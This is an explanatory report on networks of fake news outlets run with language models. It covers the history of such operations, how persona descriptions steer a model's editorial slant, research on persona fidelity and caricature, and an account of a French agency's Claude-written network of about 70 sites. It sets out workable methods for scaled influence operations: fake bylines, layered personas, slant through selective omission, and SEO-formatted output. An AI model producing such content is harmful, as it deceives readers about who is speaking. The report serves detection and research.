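# AI agents posing as news organisations on social media: how they work, what harm they do and what can be done about them

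## What is a false news outlet, and what did language models change?

A false news outlet is a website or social media account that someone presents as an independent news organisation while concealing who runs it, who writes for it or what it is for. Many look like small local papers. The masthead names a city or region, an account on X with a matching name posts links to the stories, and every article has a reporter's byline, but the newsroom and its reporters are invented. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a French advertising agency ran about 70 sites of this kind with the help of Claude, Anthropic's commercial AI model.

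### The basic terms

Most of the false outlets that investigators have exposed belonged to an influence operation, which is an organised attempt to shape opinion while hiding who is behind it. The operator can be a government ministry or a marketing firm with a paying client, and everything it publishes may be true.

Social media platforms write their rules around a narrower idea, coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which means accounts working together while misleading others about who runs them. In *Inauthentic Behavior*, Meta's policy for Facebook and Instagram, the term covers sophisticated deception in which false identities are central and the operators try to evade detection or appear authentic. Meta has dropped an earlier requirement that the operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate", so the rule as written now covers networks with purely commercial aims. Meta applies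 the rule regardless of content or ideology, so a network that posts only accurate headlines can still break it.

A false outlet usually has amplifier accounts, which are fake accounts used to share, like or comment on the operation's content. They make a story look popular to readers and to the software that ranks posts.

A language model is a program that is trained on large amounts of text and writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. An agent is a language model connected to tools and memory so that it can carry out and repeat a series of actions, such as reading a news feed, choosing a story, writing it up and publishing the post. To make the output sound like one particular newsroom, an operator uses persona conditioning, which means giving the model a standing description of the identity it should write as.

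That description includes the outlet's editorial stance, which is the political or commercial line it takes. An outlet expresses its stance through the stories it picks, how it frames them and what it leaves out. A site can promote its line aggressively without printing a false sentence, for example by covering every crime that immigrants commit and no other crimes.

Operators differ in how much of the work they hand over to the model. In several of the cases that Anthropic describes, they used it as a writer or sub-editor in a production line that people already ran and edited, rather than as an agent running a newsroom alone.

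### Three forms, and what falls outside them

An invented outlet has a new name and does not imitate a real news organisation. Its operator has to build a reputation from nothing, but no publisher will notice that it has been copied and complain.

An imitation copies a real outlet's name and design and uses a lookalike web address. The US Justice Department gave washingtonpost.pm as an example in 2024, when it announced that it was seizing 32 internet domains from a Russian operation. An imitation immediately benefits from the real outlet's reputation, but it also infringes a trademark, which gave prosecutors one of their legal grounds for the seizures. The same operation also ran invented brands, including Recent Reliable News.

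A fabricated contributor is a reporter or institute that supplies material to real outlets but does not exist or is not what it seems. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes an Iranian campaign that pitched articles to online publications under the names of seven invented journalists. Institutes can serve the same purpose. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts from Russia that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. An operator who uses a fabricated contributor has to deceive an editor before reaching any readers, but does not have to build an audience because the outlet already has one.

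Some false outlets fall between the forms. One Russian account took the name of the Chicago Daily News, a real paper that had closed in 1978 and so had no staff who could object.

An outlet can use AI or be politically biased without being false. A newspaper that uses a language model to translate or summarise doesn't deceive anyone about the source if it tells readers so and an identifiable publisher corrects errors and is legally responsible for them. Party newspapers, campaign newsletters and state broadcasters such as RT can be as slanted as any covert site, but their audiences can find out who owns them. The distinction is less clear when an outlet that discloses its owner hides where particular material came from, or passes a claim through supposedly independent channels so that the claim seems to have several sources.

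### Before language models

The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that ran fake accounts for Russian political ends, was posing as American local news by 2014. NPR's *Russian influence campaign sought to exploit Americans trust in local news* (2018) counted 48 such Twitter accounts, with names such as @MilwaukeeVoice and @ElPasoTopNews. The agency created its Chicago Daily News account in May 2014, and by July 2016 the account had some 19,000 followers. As far as NPR could tell, these accounts never posted misinformation. They posted real local headlines for years, apparently to build a readership for later use, but Twitter suspended them before the agency used them that way. The Washington Post's *What’s the Strategy of Russia’s Internet Trolls?* (2018) analysed the agency's tweets more broadly and found that its accounts shared less junk news than one might have expected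 and relied on local news sources instead.

American political operators used the same opening. In 2019 researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism described a network of hundreds of websites with names like those of town papers. Software filled most of the pages with short articles generated from public data, and the sites also ran a smaller number of stories with a conservative slant. Some of the sites disclosed their parent company's name to readers who looked hard enough, which makes them closer to declared partisan media than the Russian accounts were. Automation at the time relied on templates, which could report a house price but not make an argument.

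Operators still needed people to write arguments. In 2020, people linked to the Internet Research Agency's past activity ran Peace Data, an invented outlet for left-wing readers in English and Arabic. In *IRA Again*, a report for the network-analysis firm Graphika, Nimmo, François and colleagues (2020) concluded that six of its supposed staff had computer-generated faces. Most of the writers, however, were real. The fake editors recruited freelancers, typically novices, who seem not to have known whom they were working for. Between February and August, the site published more than 500 articles in English and 200 in Arabic, some original and some copied from elsewhere. Hiring native speakers reduced the risk that basic errors would expose the operation, but it also created witnesses.

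The outlet found few readers before Facebook removed its 13 accounts and two pages. Its English page had 198 likes. The Arabic page had about 14,000, but the daily figures suggest that many of them did not reflect real readership. A report on energy exports drew eight likes on 19 May and more than 9,600 when the page reposted it the next day in almost the same words.

Doppelganger, a campaign named by the researchers who exposed it, began in May 2022 and copied the websites of real news organisations. Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Doppelganger*, counted at least 17 copied organisations, including Bild, the Guardian and the Italian agency Ansa, and more than 50 lookalike domains. The copies had exactly the same design as the real sites but a different web address, such as spiegel.ltd instead of spiegel.de. Fake Facebook profiles posted links to them under other pages' content,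 and the campaign advertised them through pages it often abandoned after one post. The articles presented Ukraine as corrupt and Nazi and warned Germans that sanctions would leave them short of gas, bread and beer.

Attribution laundering means passing a claim through outlets or personas to hide its real source. In July 2022, for example, a copy of the Ukrainian news agency RBC's site asked readers whether they would rather live in Poland, Ukraine or Russia. Days later, a video on a false Bild site reported that 68 percent of Ukrainians wanted to live in Russia. German viewers saw what looked like a familiar newspaper citing a foreign poll, but the same operation had made both. Another copy of Bild ran polls whose results were written into the page's code before anyone voted, with percentages that added up to 95.

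Despite this effort, Alaphilippe and colleagues judged the operation a failure. Most of its engagement was fake likes the operators had bought, its French resembled a badly dubbed 1980s film, and real users mocked the writers in comments, saying they were paid in roubles. The researchers could not say for certain who was responsible. Two years later, the Justice Department alleged that three Russian companies ran Doppelganger under the direction of the Russian Presidential Administration. The operation was still running then, despite having been exposed, and EU DisinfoLab was still updating its *Doppelganger hub*, a collection of studies of the operation, in 2026.

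### Why copy the news?

For an operator, posing as a news outlet has several advantages over using a fake personal account. A news account has an excuse to post many times a day on any subject, and other people can cite it. Readers also trust it somewhat before they have read a word, particularly if it seems local. A Pew survey cited by NPR found in 2016 that 82 percent of Americans had "some" or "a lot" of confidence in local news organisations. Tom Rosenstiel, then head of the American Press Institute, told NPR that people extend some of that trust to the locality itself, even when they have never seen the publication before.

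Imitations exploit a different habit. Readers know a newspaper by its name and its look, and few check the address bar.

The survey figure is old and concerns real newsrooms, so while it explains why operators chose to pose as news outlets, it cannot show that doing so worked.

### Measuring how far an operation spreads

Likes and follower counts are a poor guide to an operation's effect, as Peace Data's 9,600 likes suggest, and outsiders rarely know what the operators were trying to achieve. Ben Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020) proposed a measure based only on what investigators can observe at the time, namely how many platforms and communities the content has reached and who has picked it up. Researchers and AI companies now use its six categories as a standard tool.

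| Category | How far the content has travelled |
|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform |
| Two | It spreads in one community across several platforms, or through several communities on one platform |
| Three | It spreads through several communities on several social media platforms |
| Four | It leaves social media, and mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other high-profile people amplify it |
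| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

Anthropic placed the French agency's network in Category Two because the articles stayed on its own websites and their matching accounts. It gave Category Four to a Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic whose content aired daily on an FM radio station and reached other local news outlets.

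The scale measures spread, so a high rating does not prove that anyone changed their mind. The top category is also mixed, because an operation with hardly any audience can enter it by calling for violence. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that need to go viral better than those that don't aim for wide exposure. An article written for a few hundred diplomats under an invented analyst's name could achieve its aim and still score low.

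### What language models changed

The most direct change is that articles cost less to write. Peace Data's fake editors had to advertise for contributors and offered up to $75 an article, Stubbs reported for Reuters at the time. At that rate, a hundred articles could cost $7,500, not counting the hours spent corresponding with freelancers and keeping up the pretence. A language model can draft a passable article in under a minute for cents.

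Language models also changed translation. Michigan Public (2024) reported that by 2024 Doppelganger was using OpenAI's tools to translate Russian articles into English and French, convert website articles into Facebook posts and write comments in several languages. The operation could now easily avoid the clumsy French that had helped to expose it two years earlier, so investigators lost a clue they had long relied on.

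One person writing as ten reporters tends to repeat the same phrases and mistakes. Peace Data avoided this by using real writers; its website listed 22 contributors. With persona conditioning, an operator can instead keep a separate description for each byline and outlet, and have one model write for all of them. The operator can also use this method to rewrite a single source story with a left-wing slant for one site and a right-wing slant for another, as Anthropic found the French agency doing.

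Language models make it easy to open another website, but they do much less to bring it readers. Nimmo, by then an investigator at OpenAI, said in 2024 that the first operations the company exposed all mixed human and machine writing. AI had raised their volume and improved their translations without solving the problem of distribution, he said in KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*. OpenAI's view had changed little by October 2026, when it said that the Iranian journalists and a Russian front institute "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with some of the workflows made easier, as Antoniuk reported. In the same investigation, the campaigns that placed stories in established outlets appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using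 ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

Replacing freelancers with language models also changed who can detect a false outlet. Peace Data's writers could tell investigators how the outlet had recruited and edited them. With a model there is no writer to interview, but the company that hosts it can see the operators' requests, sometimes while they are still planning the campaign and before they have posted anything. Much of what is publicly known about AI-written outlets comes from these companies, but a model's maker can't see the requests of operators who run a freely downloadable model on private machines.

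## How does a language model keep up a news identity and an editorial line?

In persona conditioning, software puts a description of the outlet in front of every request to the model, whether the model is hosted or runs on a private machine. This doesn't change the model itself. The model continues whatever text it receives, and text that opens by describing a combative small-town paper will most likely continue in that paper's voice.

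### Writing one token at a time

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, based on the text so far. The software around the model picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Let *c* be the standing description of the outlet, *x* the news item it has to cover, and *y* the finished article, a string of tokens from y₁ to y_T. The probability that the model writes exactly that article is

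P(y | c, x) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, c, x), for t = 1 to T.

The upright bar means "given" and the symbol ∏ means "multiply together". The formula multiplies the probability of the first token, given the description and the news item, by the probability of the second token, given the description, the news item and the first token, and so on to the end of the article.

The description *c* appears in each of those factors, so it affects the whole article, not only the opening. Each token also becomes part of the context for the tokens after it. For example, once a headline contains "hike", an indignant first paragraph becomes more probable.

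Small differences in token probability compound quickly because they multiply across a passage. If each of 100 tokens is 5 percent more probable under one outlet's description than under another's, the whole passage is about 130 times more probable under the first (1.05 to the power of 100), even though no single word identifies the outlet.

An operator can therefore hold *x* fixed, change *c*, and get different words, emphasis and omissions. The model needs no special mechanism to leave out a fact, because an article without that fact is another possible *y*, and some descriptions make it more probable.

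*LLMpedia* (2026), a project in which models write encyclopedia articles, shows that the effect goes beyond vocabulary. The articles named more progressive figures under a left-leaning persona and more established institutional figures under a conservative one. When GPT-5-mini wrote about the same subject under different personas, the overlap between its section headings scored only 0.02 to 0.06, where 1 means identical.

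The formula also points to a weakness. The model receives both the description and the news item as text, and the description won't necessarily have more influence on the article. If the description is short and the news item is long and strongly worded, the article can take on the news item's slant.

### One fare rise, two outlets

A news item from an invented town, Tarnbridge, contains five facts. The council is raising the adult single bus fare from £2 to £2.40 on 1 March. This is the first rise in four years. The money will restore two evening routes. Children under 16 will still travel free. About 1,900 residents signed a petition against the rise.

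Two invented outlets cover the story. The *Courier* supports the council and public transport, and the *Watchman* opposes council spending.

| | *Tarnbridge Courier* | *Tarnbridge Watchman* |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | Evening buses to return to Tarnbridge | Council hits bus users with 20% fare hike |
| Post | Good news if you're out after dark: two evening routes are coming back. Singles will be £2.40, the first change in four years, and under-16s still ride free. | Tarnbridge council is putting singles up from £2 to £2.40 on 1 March, ignoring 1,900 residents who signed a petition. Where does it end? |
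| Selection | Keeps the routes, the four-year gap and free travel for children. Drops the petition and the old fare. | Keeps the old fare, the date and the petition. Drops the routes, the four-year gap and free travel for children. |
| Framing | The story is about a service coming back. The new price is a detail, and nobody in the text raises it. | The story is about something the council does to passengers. A percentage makes 40p look larger. |
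| Tone | "Good news" | "Hits", "hike", "ignoring" and the closing question |

A fact-checker would find little to correct in either version. The word "ignoring" comes closest to a false claim, since the facts show only that the council went ahead. The choice of which facts to include creates most of the slant and is also the hardest to see, because readers aren't told about the petition in the *Courier* or what the money is for in the *Watchman*.

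A writer can slant an article through framing and tone while keeping every fact. In *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, Liu (2026) had a model rewrite 60 news articles into 540 slanted versions, under a rule that no version could add or drop a fact. The slant came from loaded wording, from which person or organisation was put in the foreground, or from the order of the information. Liu then asked three other models, from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families, to identify the slant and write a neutral version without seeing the original.

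The models preserved most of the facts, scoring about 0.84 out of 1, but reversed only 4 to 7 percent of the slanting edits. Even when a model had correctly named both the type and direction of the slant, it reversed only 75 of 1,052 edits. Changes to the order of information were the hardest to undo. The measure counts reversals of specific edits, so it may understate the improvement in rewrites that became fairer in other ways. Still, the result suggests that an aggregator can't rely on a second model to remove the slant from a story.

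Framing also affects how language models rate news. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested matched headlines on models from four families and found that the framing shifted their ratings of how misleading and how serious a story was. Platforms and search engines use such models to rank and moderate news.

None of this requires bad intentions. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) used the same technique to make stories more acceptable to readers of the other party. It instructed OpenAI's o3-mini to lower a story's emotional intensity and adopt a conservative communication style while preserving the facts. In one result, Donald Trump's stance on the Civil Rights Act was "viewed as" permitting discrimination, which turned an accusation into an opinion held by unnamed people.

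### What makes the identity look continuous

A model keeps nothing from one request to the next. An outlet can seem to have the same character for months because software assembles a suitable text for the model at each request. That text and the checks around it can be divided into five layers.

The **outlet description** gives the model the outlet's name, location, readership and voice. It easily changes the model's vocabulary but is a poor way to convey what a finished post looks like. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker et al., 2026) tested how well small models predict real users' replies to posts. For English-speaking users, Llama 3.1's replies were almost five times as long as the real ones when it had only a written biography of each user, but only about 12 percent longer when it had the user's earlier replies instead. The study covered individuals,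 but a newsroom's habits are probably just as hard to capture in a description.

A persona description also leaves the model's own writing habits in place. In *LLMpedia*, changing the persona hardly affected how often the articles used small connecting words such as "the" and "of", with similarity scores of 0.96 to 0.98 out of 1. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, ran a simulated social network on several different models. From wording alone, they could identify the model behind an account 92 percent of the time and the persona 33 percent of the time. The persona figure is 14 times what guessing would achieve, so personas do affect wording, but the underlying model affects it much more. If one model writes for several outlets, they may therefore share habits of wording that investigators can look for, even if each outlet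 has a different description.

The **stance** sets which side the outlet takes and what the model should treat as important. The simplest failure is that it has too little effect. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine models summarise 1,000 news articles with a left-wing, right-wing or centrist slant, and used Gemini 3 Pro to judge the results. When asked for a left-wing summary, Grok 4 produced one that Gemini rated left-wing 95 percent of the time, and GPT-5 did so 89 percent of the time. For right-wing summaries, the figures were 83 and about 60 percent. Qwen 3, a smaller downloadable model, reached only 12 percent for left-wing summaries and 7 percent for right-wing ones.

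Most failures were centrist rather than on the opposite side. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training may favour cautious, centrist language, but they didn't test this. The models date from 2025 and a single model did all the judging, so the ranking matters less than the pattern. An operator can't assume that a model will keep to an editorial line just because the description includes one.

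The **source feed** supplies the news item *x*. A model's training ends on some date, and without a feed it can only write about events before that date or make things up. The feed gives an outlet's articles current news with real names, dates and figures, but it also passes on any mistakes it contains. If the feed draws on stories that other outlets have rewritten, some of the facts are already missing.

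A **fixed output format** sets the headline, byline, length and order of parts, so that hundreds of pages look like the work of one newsroom. Software can check the word count or detect a missing byline without analysing the meaning of the article. The format visibly fails when the published text includes a remark from the model to its operator. It can also make coverage too uniform, with reports on a fire, an election and a school fair all following exactly the same structure.

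**Stored memory** is a record of what the outlet has published, from which the software selects items to include in the next request. The selection can be small, as it was in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), which simulated a technology forum. The agents had no memory of their own, so the simulator kept the history and passed parts of it into each request. It left out anything more than 96 rounds old, showed an agent that opened a thread at most three earlier replies, and never showed agents their own posts. Roytburg and Ippolito gave each agent a recap of its recent activity and a one-line reminder of its persona.

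An agent posing as a news outlet has more to remember than one posing as a forum user. With too little memory, it may endorse a candidate in March and attack the same candidate in May without explanation, or give its long-serving editor a new name. A larger memory creates a different problem, because the agent repeats stored mistakes as established fact in later articles.

### How well a persona holds

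Persona fidelity is how reliably a model's output shows the traits and stance assigned to it. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, measured it on four models small enough to run on ordinary hardware, including Gemini Nano, which Google builds into the Chrome browser.

Olejnik wrote eight personas, ranging from far left to far right. Each had a style, a tone and an instruction, such as to agree or to be sceptical. The models wrote 11,520 replies in character to 180 threads from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. In one condition, they answered the original post. In the other, they answered the comment that had changed the poster's mind, so they had to argue against a strong opponent.

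Another language model then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on style, tone and political stance. Persona fidelity is the plain average:

PF = (style + tone + stance) / 3.

A reply that scored 5 for stance, 4 for tone and 3 for style would get 4. The median across the models was between 4.1 and 4.3. None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal.

Arguing with an opponent made the personas more partisan. On a separate score for ideological adherence, with a maximum of 4.6, they received 3.39–3.75 for direct replies and 3.88–4.05 for rebuttals. Depending on the model, the judge marked 42–64 percent of the far-left and far-right personas' direct replies as extreme, compared with 69–85 percent of their rebuttals. Length was much harder to control. Only 3–25 percent of direct replies came within a fifth of the target of about 300 characters.

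These results show that a small, private model can keep to a political line for the length of a reply. No human rated the replies, so the results don't show whether people would find them convincing or authentic. The judge was a version of Qwen3, which was also one of the four models tested, but it didn't obviously favour Qwen3's replies, which scored lowest on fidelity in most comparisons. A more serious problem is that the judge scored replies on the traits listed in the description, so a reply that displays those traits crudely can score as well as one that displays them naturally, or better.

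The data only partly support Olejnik's further conclusion that extreme personas are more consistent than moderate ones and therefore easier to automate. Far-left and far-right personas did score higher on adherence than moderates, but 30 percent of that score is for forceful rhetoric, which a moderate persona has less reason to use. The two personas whose scores varied most from topic to topic were both extreme.

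The study also concludes that the persona matters more than the model, because average scores differed little between the four models. Roytburg and Ippolito measured different things and found a larger role for the model. They could recognise the model far more easily than the persona, and in their networks of four models, the choice of model explained 32 percent of the variation in how many comments a post received, against 6 percent for the persona. So the persona description largely determines what an account argues, while the model affects how it sounds and, at least when other agents are the audience, how much response it gets.

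### Comparing generated accounts with real ones

A persona can match its description closely and still look nothing like a real account. Ng and Carley (2025) tested this in *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?* using AuraSight, a fictional dispute over a song contest winner who comes from one invented country and represents another. They built 169 personas by hand to represent ordinary people, fans and news organisations on both sides, each with a community, a stance, a set of storylines and a rate of posting. GPT-4.1-mini used these to generate more personas, until the simulation had 45,745 accounts and 77,037 posts. Software, rather than the agents, decided who interacted with whom, so the study can't show whether agents would coordinate by themselves.

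Ng and Carley compared the posts with figures from about 200 million real X accounts, which they had earlier sorted into bots and people.

| Average per post | Generated accounts | Real bots | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Words with positive sentiment | 0.003 | 2.88 | 3.10 |
| Words with negative sentiment | 0.01 | 1.56 | 1.59 |
| Abusive words | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
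| Hashtags | 1.93 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

The generated posts contained many self-references and hashtags and showed almost no emotion, partly because the researchers had told the model to add hashtags and had removed randomness from its choice of words. Better instructions narrowed the gap with human posts. When the researchers added sample posts to the request, the number of positive words rose to 0.53, still less than a fifth of the human figure.

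Ng and Carley combine the results for all the accounts and don't report the news accounts separately, so we can't tell from their study whether a model imitates a news outlet better or worse than it imitates a fan. A rate of 1.38 first-person pronouns per post may be only a little high for a fan, but it would be very odd for a news organisation.

### What happens to a story as it passes along a chain

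Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) reported results for news organisations in *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o 21 personas, including a politically neutral news agency and a sensationalist one, and had each persona rewrite a short article 30 times in a row, working from its own previous version. The ten articles covered subjects from crime statistics to tennis. After every rewrite, a second model checked whether the text still contained the answers to ten factual questions about the original. The score was the number of missing answers, averaged over the 30 rewrites.

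The neutral news agency lost the least, averaging below two. The sensationalist agency lost between two and three. The young parent lost the most, at 5.48, followed by a conservative religious leader.

The persona told to exaggerate preserved more facts than the worried parent did, probably because the score counts missing facts but does not penalise invented ones. The parent persona's instructions were to play down anything unsuitable for children, so a report on murder rates would quickly lose its figures. A sensationalist outlet has good reason to keep the figures and add alarming material around them, which would hardly affect the score.

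Losses were far greater when different personas took turns rewriting an article. Of 210 combinations of article and mixed chain, 179 lost more than three answers on average, compared with 66 of 210 when one persona did all the rewriting. Maurya and colleagues label this level of loss "propaganda". That label is too strong, because a fair summary that left out four minor details would also qualify.

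The finding still matters for false outlets because attribution laundering works through such chains of retelling, and each retelling may remove the names, dates and figures a reader would need to check the claim.

### Caricature

*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) provides the most thorough evidence against faithful imitation. The researchers chose 1,186 real X users who had posted about the 2024 US presidential election and asked six models to imitate them by replying to the same posts they had answered. The models received either just a score for the user's political leaning or the user's name, biography and 30 past posts.

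The score alone had little effect. When DeepSeek imitated Republican users, its replies were recognisably Republican about 45 percent of the time with the score alone and 95 percent of the time with the past posts. But the posts also made its replies for politically neutral users less neutral. The share of those replies that were neutral fell from 71 percent with the score alone to 13 percent with the posts.

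The extra material also made the models exaggerate. About one human reply in eight contained an emoji and one in 27 a hashtag, whereas both appeared in more than 49 percent of Mistral's replies. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as real users did. About 5 percent of the human replies were toxic by a standard automated measure, and Google's models exceeded that level once they had past posts to imitate. The models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. Nudo and colleagues call this pattern "generative exaggeration", in which the model repeats a person's most conspicuous traits more often than the person does.

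Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, tested which statements in a persona make a language model exaggerate partisan division. They built personas from answers to a 2020 US election survey and then removed political statements one layer at a time. The full personas overstated the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other by 15 points on a 100-point scale. Removing the lists of people and groups that each persona loved or hated brought the gap back to the survey's level. The agents still attributed every good quality to their own party and every bad one to the other until the researchers also removed the statement of party membership.

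The same edits changed a simulated network of 500 agents. With full personas, almost no agents followed any from the other party. With the partisan statements removed, the share of links between parties approached the 21.5 percent that an earlier study measured among US state legislators on Twitter. Removing the statements only from the agents' public profiles had little effect, so the private descriptions were causing the behaviour. Adding a love or hatred of soccer to the personas didn't weaken the effect of the political statements either.

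Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the cause is salience. A survey records where people stand on each question but not how much they care about it. In a persona, each answer becomes a standing instruction, as if the person were always thinking about it. In the formula, each answer is part of *c*, so it enters every factor, whether the subject is abortion or the weather.

This seems to contradict the evidence of blandness from Kennedy and colleagues and from the AuraSight accounts. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, also notes that simulated discussions often drift towards consensus, while real platforms are known for conflict. Much of the difference depends on what the model is given. A bare label such as "right-leaning" tends to produce cautious, moderate text, whereas past posts or a list of loves and hates tend to produce relentlessly partisan text.

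How much the description affects the writing also depends on the task. A summary has to follow its source closely, so the description shows less, while a reply to an opponent invites argument. Neither factor explains everything, since Kennedy and colleagues included sample slanted texts in their requests and the smaller models still wrote like centrists. In practice, an operator has to avoid creating either an outlet with no discernible line or one that sounds like a parody.

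### Do findings about people apply to news outlets?

Most of this research concerns individual people or imitations of them, such as Olejnik's personas, Nudo's X users, Michailidis's survey respondents and Schwager's commenters. They mostly wrote short replies, and there are good reasons to expect a news outlet to behave differently.

People change the subject, make jokes and hold views that don't fit their party. A model that removes these inconsistencies imitates a person poorly but perhaps imitates a newspaper passably, because newspaper editors deliberately remove them too by applying a house style. Olejnik proposes that excessive consistency could help to expose artificial accounts, but this signal would probably be weaker for an outlet, because readers expect a newspaper to sound the same every day. A fixed format also makes it easy to keep emojis and partisan hashtags, the clearest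 signs of caricature on X, out of an article.

The salience of the political stance could do more damage. A real local paper with strong political views still spends most of its pages on roadworks, football and planning applications. An AI-written version may find a political angle in all of them if its stance works as an instruction that is always active. None of the persona studies tested this, but it follows from the explanation that Michailidis and colleagues give.

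The closest test of how models imitate a whole news outlet is *Imitating AI agents increase diversity in homogeneous information environments* (Johansen and Baumann, 2025). Johansen and Baumann collected all 104,761 digital news articles published in Denmark in 2022, then simulated a market in which GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout replaced some of the articles with rewritten versions of other coverage of the same events. The models were explicitly instructed to represent a particular outlet.

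The imitations were still distinguishable from human journalism. They named fewer people, places and organisations and contained far fewer numbers. Their language was more emotionally charged, which is the opposite of what Ng and Carley found in social media posts. They also left out much more of the original information than they added, and they left out more when a model combined several sources than when it worked from one. DeepSeek's articles were longer than the journalists' but still included fewer names and figures.

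The outlets in that study were real and the aim wasn't deception, but a false outlet that rewrites other people's reporting faces the same problem. Its articles can have the right masthead, length and political line but still lack the detail a reporter would get by attending the council meeting. That would matter less for a site whose readers see only the headline and a post, as in the Tarnbridge example, than for one whose operators want journalists to cite it.

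Johansen and Baumann compared articles about the same event, so their study doesn't test which events an outlet would choose to cover. The other experiments also gave the model its story or topic, or let it react to a feed of other accounts' posts. Over months, an outlet's editorial line depends heavily on which stories it covers. An agent that picks its own stories from a feed would have to make that choice hundreds of times without drifting to the centre or into parody.

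## How have networks of AI-written outlets operated in practice?

In the best-documented networks, people set up the outlets and chose their audiences, and software gave the model one narrow task at a time, such as rewriting an article or drafting a video script. None of these networks left a model to run a newsroom by itself. The networks differ mostly in who ran them, where their stories came from and what the model did besides writing.

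### A French agency with about 70 newsrooms

Investigators have described the French advertising agency's network in the most detail. Anthropic attributes it to LKM Company and labels it GTG-54002. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's term for anyone it has observed abusing AI.

The operator registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025. Each of the roughly 70 sites posed as an independent local newsroom and had its own X account. More than 250 other X accounts commented on and shared the stories. The operator created most of these accounts in June and July 2025, while setting up the sites, and gave many of them AI-generated profile photos.

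Claude wrote original articles and rewrote articles by real journalists to suit each site's country and political angle. Every request specified JSON, a format with labelled fields that other software can read. The JSON had to contain text already formatted for the web, within an exact character limit and with three or four links to other pages on the same site. Because each article arrived in the same form, the operator's software could publish it without anyone laying out a page. The links were included for search engines, which use them to judge how authoritative a site is.

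The network published at least 8,913 articles, or about 127 per site, in roughly 20 languages. At the top rate Peace Data offered its freelancers in 2020, that many articles would have cost almost $670,000.

The network regularly rewrote a single story with opposite political slants for different audiences, as in the Tarnbridge example. Anthropic has not published a pair of these articles, so its account doesn't show whether the versions differed only in wording or also in the facts they reported.

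The operator also had Claude add political angles to stories that had none, presumably so that a site could keep promoting its political line on days without suitable news. The network republished other stories from one region for readers in an unrelated one, without the original context. Those readers would have little chance of noticing what was missing, and people who knew the facts were unlikely to see the article.

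The articles carried the names of reporters who did not exist. Several bylines make a site look as if it has a staff, and a model can generate as many as the operator wants.

### How investigators connected the sites

Anthropic found the operator's account during wider investigations into influence operations. The strongest evidence that the sites belonged together was that they all ran from a single deployment (one installation of website software), which led back to one hosting account. Unrelated newspapers often use the same hosting company, but they have no reason to share an account.

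The registration dates are weaker evidence on their own, since any publisher might register several domains at once. They are suspicious here because local papers in dozens of places would not normally all register their domains from France within ten weeks, at the same time as hundreds of new accounts began commenting on their stories.

On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The tone varied to suit readers in each region, and many X accounts shared the links at the same time. Real newspapers also publish near-identical text within minutes when they run a news agency's story, but they normally credit the agency, and the agency doesn't vary the tone by region.

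These traces show that one operator ran the sites, but they do not identify the operator. Anthropic names LKM Company but explains in less detail how it linked the account to the company. LKM Company does not seem to have responded publicly. Batista (2026), in *Manipulação política antes das eleições?*, an article for the Brazilian technology site BIT magazine, points out that both the figures and the attribution come from Anthropic's own investigation. Anthropic published the identifier of the shared deployment and a sample of the domains, so other researchers can check whether the sites are connected to each other, but not whether they are connected to LKM Company.

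Anthropic says it disrupted the network early, before it could build an authentic audience. But Anthropic's report covers activity it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the network still had at least eleven weeks after the September burst to keep publishing.

### Who was paying?

The network supported different political sides in different places, mainly in the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Anthropic concludes that LKM was selling "influence-as-a-service", in which a private company promotes whatever line its client pays for. An operator that wants to divide a country may also support both sides, as the Internet Research Agency did in the United States, so the inconsistency alone does not prove that LKM was working for clients. But paying clients are a simpler explanation, because LKM is an advertising agency and its targets have so little in common.

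The Congolese material is the best clue to a possible client. Anthropic counted 318 articles about Congo, which typically supported its government on mineral deals and the tensions with Rwanda. Anthropic calls this a heavy focus, although it is less than 4 percent of all the articles. The accounts on X are better evidence. In the first weeks, the vast majority of the fake personas following the outlets had ties to Congo, and the Congolese news page was the most popular in the network. An account that described itself as a Congolese civilian "digital army" also followed several of the outlets, but this is weaker evidence because anyone can follow an account.

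Anthropic saw signs that at least one client who stood to gain from the conflict may have been behind the material, but it could not confirm who had commissioned it. It found no evidence that any government directed the work. *L'IA d'Anthropic Claude a été utilisée pour des opérations d'influence*, a Radio France Internationale article republished by the Senegalese site PressAfrik, does not identify the clients.

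### A news site as one part of a larger product

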